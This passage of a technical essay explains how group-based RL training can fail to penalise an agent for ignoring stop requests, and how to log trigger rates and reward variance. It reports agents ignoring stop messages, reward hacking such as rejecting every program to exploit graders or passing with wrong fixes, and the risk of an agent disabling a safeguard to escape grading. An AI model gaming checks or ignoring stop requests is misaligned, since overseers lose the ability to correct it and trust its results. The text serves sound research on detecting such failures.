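Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

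Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for obeying the stop request and 0 for ignoring it. If it ignores the request once, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. If the agent obeys all eight times, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The same happens if the agent ignores the request all eight times, although that is when it most needs correcting.

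If a behaviour appears independently in a share p of attempts, the probability that a group of G attempts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain it (1 − 0.99⁸). The other 92.3% provide no signal about it. A batch of 32 groups contains two or three useful ones on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none. Training can still reduce such a behaviour over thousands of groups, partly because dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone violation a large negative advantage, but more groups don't help if the behaviour never appears.

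Developers can make the groups larger. With 64 attempts per group, 47% of groups would contain a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts, but each group would take eight times as much compute as a group of eight. Raising the trigger rate often takes less compute. Suppose the behaviour appears in 1% of attempts because only a fifth of them receive the stop message and the agent ignores 5% of the messages it receives. If every attempt received the message, about 34% of groups of eight would contain a violation, with no extra compute.

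### Groups that vary for another reason

He and colleagues propose logging the share of groups whose rewards are practically identical, which they call the advantage collapse rate. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found rates of 28% to 45%, while the usual loss and accuracy curves looked stable. Across 245 training set-ups, the rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Model size and problem difficulty probably explain some of this link, because they also differed between set-ups and affect both the rate and final accuracy.

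The collapse rate can look healthy even when no stop message arrives, because most rewards have several parts. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows how the variance of a combined reward splits into the variances of its parts. If T is the reward for formatting and V the penalty for ignoring the message, then

variance of (T − V) = variance of T + variance of V − 2 × covariance of T and V

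If the message never arrives, V is zero in every attempt and the last two terms disappear. The attempts still differ in how many documents the agent formatted correctly, so the group produces a signal only about formatting. Developers therefore need to log the variance of each part of the reward separately.

### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO, a training method from 2025, discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward and samples other groups to replace them. *DSPO* (2025), which trains search agents, uses a similar filter. For rewards of 0 and 1, it keeps a group of G attempts only if the rewards add up to more than 0 and less than G.

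This keeps uniform groups from diluting each update, but developers have to generate more attempts. If the violation rate is 1% and the reward depends only on violations, filling a batch of 32 groups would take about 414 groups, or 3,300 attempts instead of 256. If the stop message never arrives, all groups are uniform and the batch never fills. If the reward also covers formatting, the filter keeps groups in which the formatting varied, whether or not the agent received a stop message. In one comparison run, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) replaced a quality measure with random scores, and the filter then kept most groups in which all attempts had the same outcome. A group that passes the filter may therefore contain no useful information.

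The filter can also hide faults. If a broken scorer gives every attempt the same reward, its tasks drop out of training without an error message. Filtering also changes the violation rate, which would be about 13% instead of 1% among the groups kept in the example above. Developers should therefore calculate rates before filtering and record how many groups the filter discards from each task.

Identical rewards can also be a sign of success. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that after training, low-variance groups dominated, especially where the mean reward was close to 1. When a penalty works, the agent eventually stops incurring it, so the penalty no longer provides a training signal.

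He et al. try to recover a training signal from groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. They add invented rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. If every real attempt has succeeded, the invented rewards are lower, so the real attempts all get positive advantages. This raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points. Using the method with the stop-request penalty would be risky. If the stop requests had not arrived, training would reinforce eight attempts that never tested obedience.

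#### Tasks that leave training

Some developers stop sampling a task once the model has mastered it. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way, retiring each task once all eight attempts in a group had succeeded. They kept retired tasks in their measure of training reward and gave them full marks. Between steps 250 and 450, the smaller model's score on a separate benchmark fell by 13.4% of its value, while the training measure fell by 3.4%.

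When Liu and colleagues retested the model on a sample of the retired tasks, its average reward had fallen from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A larger model trained on the same tasks stayed at 0.97, so such forgetting is not inevitable. An agent that obeys every stop request early in training could likewise start ignoring some after the stop-request tasks are retired, and the training record would not show it.

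### Rewards for triggers that failed

A scorer may also reward an agent for obeying a stop message that never arrived. Suppose it gives 1 to any attempt with no edits after the message was due. In a group of eight, the agent finishes early in two attempts and receives no message, stops when told in three, and carries on in three. The five attempts without late edits each get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three each get −1.29. Training therefore reinforces finishing early as strongly as obeying. As the agent becomes faster, it receives fewer messages and more reward, although it may be no more willing to stop. If used in training, the τ-bench scorer that Zhu and colleagues examined would reward an agent for saying nothing on impossible tasks.

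#### Faults found during a training run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments and audited its attempts every one to three days. Each audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. By the end, they had made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

One task was to write a graphics driver that compiles small programs, and in 93% of the visible compilation tests, the program was supposed to fail to compile. Rejecting every program accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.76. The best honest attempt scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues fixed 16 environments where a constant answer or a similar shortcut earned much of the score.

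In another environment, agents had to write a server in Rust, and the grader was supposed to run it in a sandbox. The sandbox never took effect because the tool that created it failed to start, and the grader silently ran the program without it. The fault was discovered when a supposed Rust server launched another server written in Python.

Faults can also make rewards too low. If the environment fails and returns a score of zero, the algorithm treats the attempt as bad. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros bias training because they depend on what the agent does. If attempts that use a lot of memory crash more often, for instance, the agent will learn to avoid whatever uses memory.

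Zarov and colleagues grade the attempt even when a safeguard fails, and they record the failure. If they gave no grade, an agent could escape grading by disabling the safeguard. Developers can usually set aside undecidable runs in an evaluation, but in training they also need to check whether the agent caused the fault.

To stop constant answers from earning rewards, Zarov and colleagues used measures such as Youden's J:

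J = pass rate on valid cases + pass rate on invalid cases − 1

A driver that rejects everything gets every valid case wrong and every invalid case right, so J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect driver scores 1. Trivial programs are also run through the scorer to confirm that they earn almost nothing. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a similar check to an environment for diagnosing faults in training jobs. A simple keyword rule scored 1.000 on an early version that leaked answers, and 0.296 after the leak was fixed.

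#### How often wrong answers earn rewards

In coding tasks, a model can earn reward for a wrong program if the tests never exercise the part it got wrong. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual validation, which confirms that the tests reject the faulty program and accept the correct fix. In 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong fix still earned full reward.

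They then strengthened the tests and trained two models on 4,889 of these tasks, one with each version of the tests. By step 250, the model with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model with the stronger tests. But the model with the stronger tests did better on a separate benchmark, scoring 59.1% at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350 steps.

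*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead measured how many passing attempts were wrong. Among 873 attempts from the training data of an existing coding agent, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong fixes. The figure was 5.4% in a second set of training data. All the reviewers were language models, so these rates are approximate.

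False rewards don't always do much harm. In a preregistered experiment on programming problems, cited by Rajan, leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Liu and colleagues compared only tasks with weak tests, so the benefit they found would probably be smaller in an ordinary mix of tasks. Repairs can also introduce errors. A language model wrote repair tests for Rajan, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix.

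### What to log during training

Developers need four measurements to tell whether a penalty is working:

- the trigger rate over all attempts, before any filtering
- the frequency of the target behaviour, over all attempts and over triggered attempts
- the variance of each part of the reward within groups
- the result of a separate test that is known to trigger the behaviour and plays no part in training

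*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) is a useful model for the separate test. It builds opportunities to cheat into command-line tasks so that a program can detect each one the agent takes. For stop requests, the test could be a fixed set of folders of half-finished work, with a stop request already waiting in each. Developers would run the test on the agent at regular intervals. Each time, they would also run it on a script that ignores every request, to confirm that the test still detects disobedience.

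These measurements help explain why a violation rate is falling. The agent may have improved, or the trigger may have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues warn that similar changes in reward can have different causes. In the invented log below, violations fall from 16% to 2% of all attempts in each of three cases.

| Measurement | Start of training | Better agent | Vanished trigger | Improvement in training only |
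|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 80% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Requests ignored, triggered attempts | 20% | 2.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Violations, all attempts | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Groups of eight with a violation | 75% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Requests ignored, separate test | 20% | 3% | 20% | 19% |

The overall violation rate and the share of groups with a violation are the same in all three cases, so neither shows what happened. In the vanished-trigger case, the agent ignores requests as often as before but receives far fewer, perhaps because training has made it faster. The separate test confirms that its behaviour hasn't changed, which is useful because the few attempts that still receive a message may come from unusually messy folders.

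In the last column, the agent may have learned to recognise the wording of the training messages, or the training scorer may have stopped detecting violations. Running the disobedient script through the training harness would distinguish between these explanations. If the scorer flags every attempt by the script, it still works, and the developers should vary the messages.

If the trigger has vanished, the developers should restore it and find the training step at which the trigger rate began to fall, because the penalty affected fewer and fewer attempts from then on.
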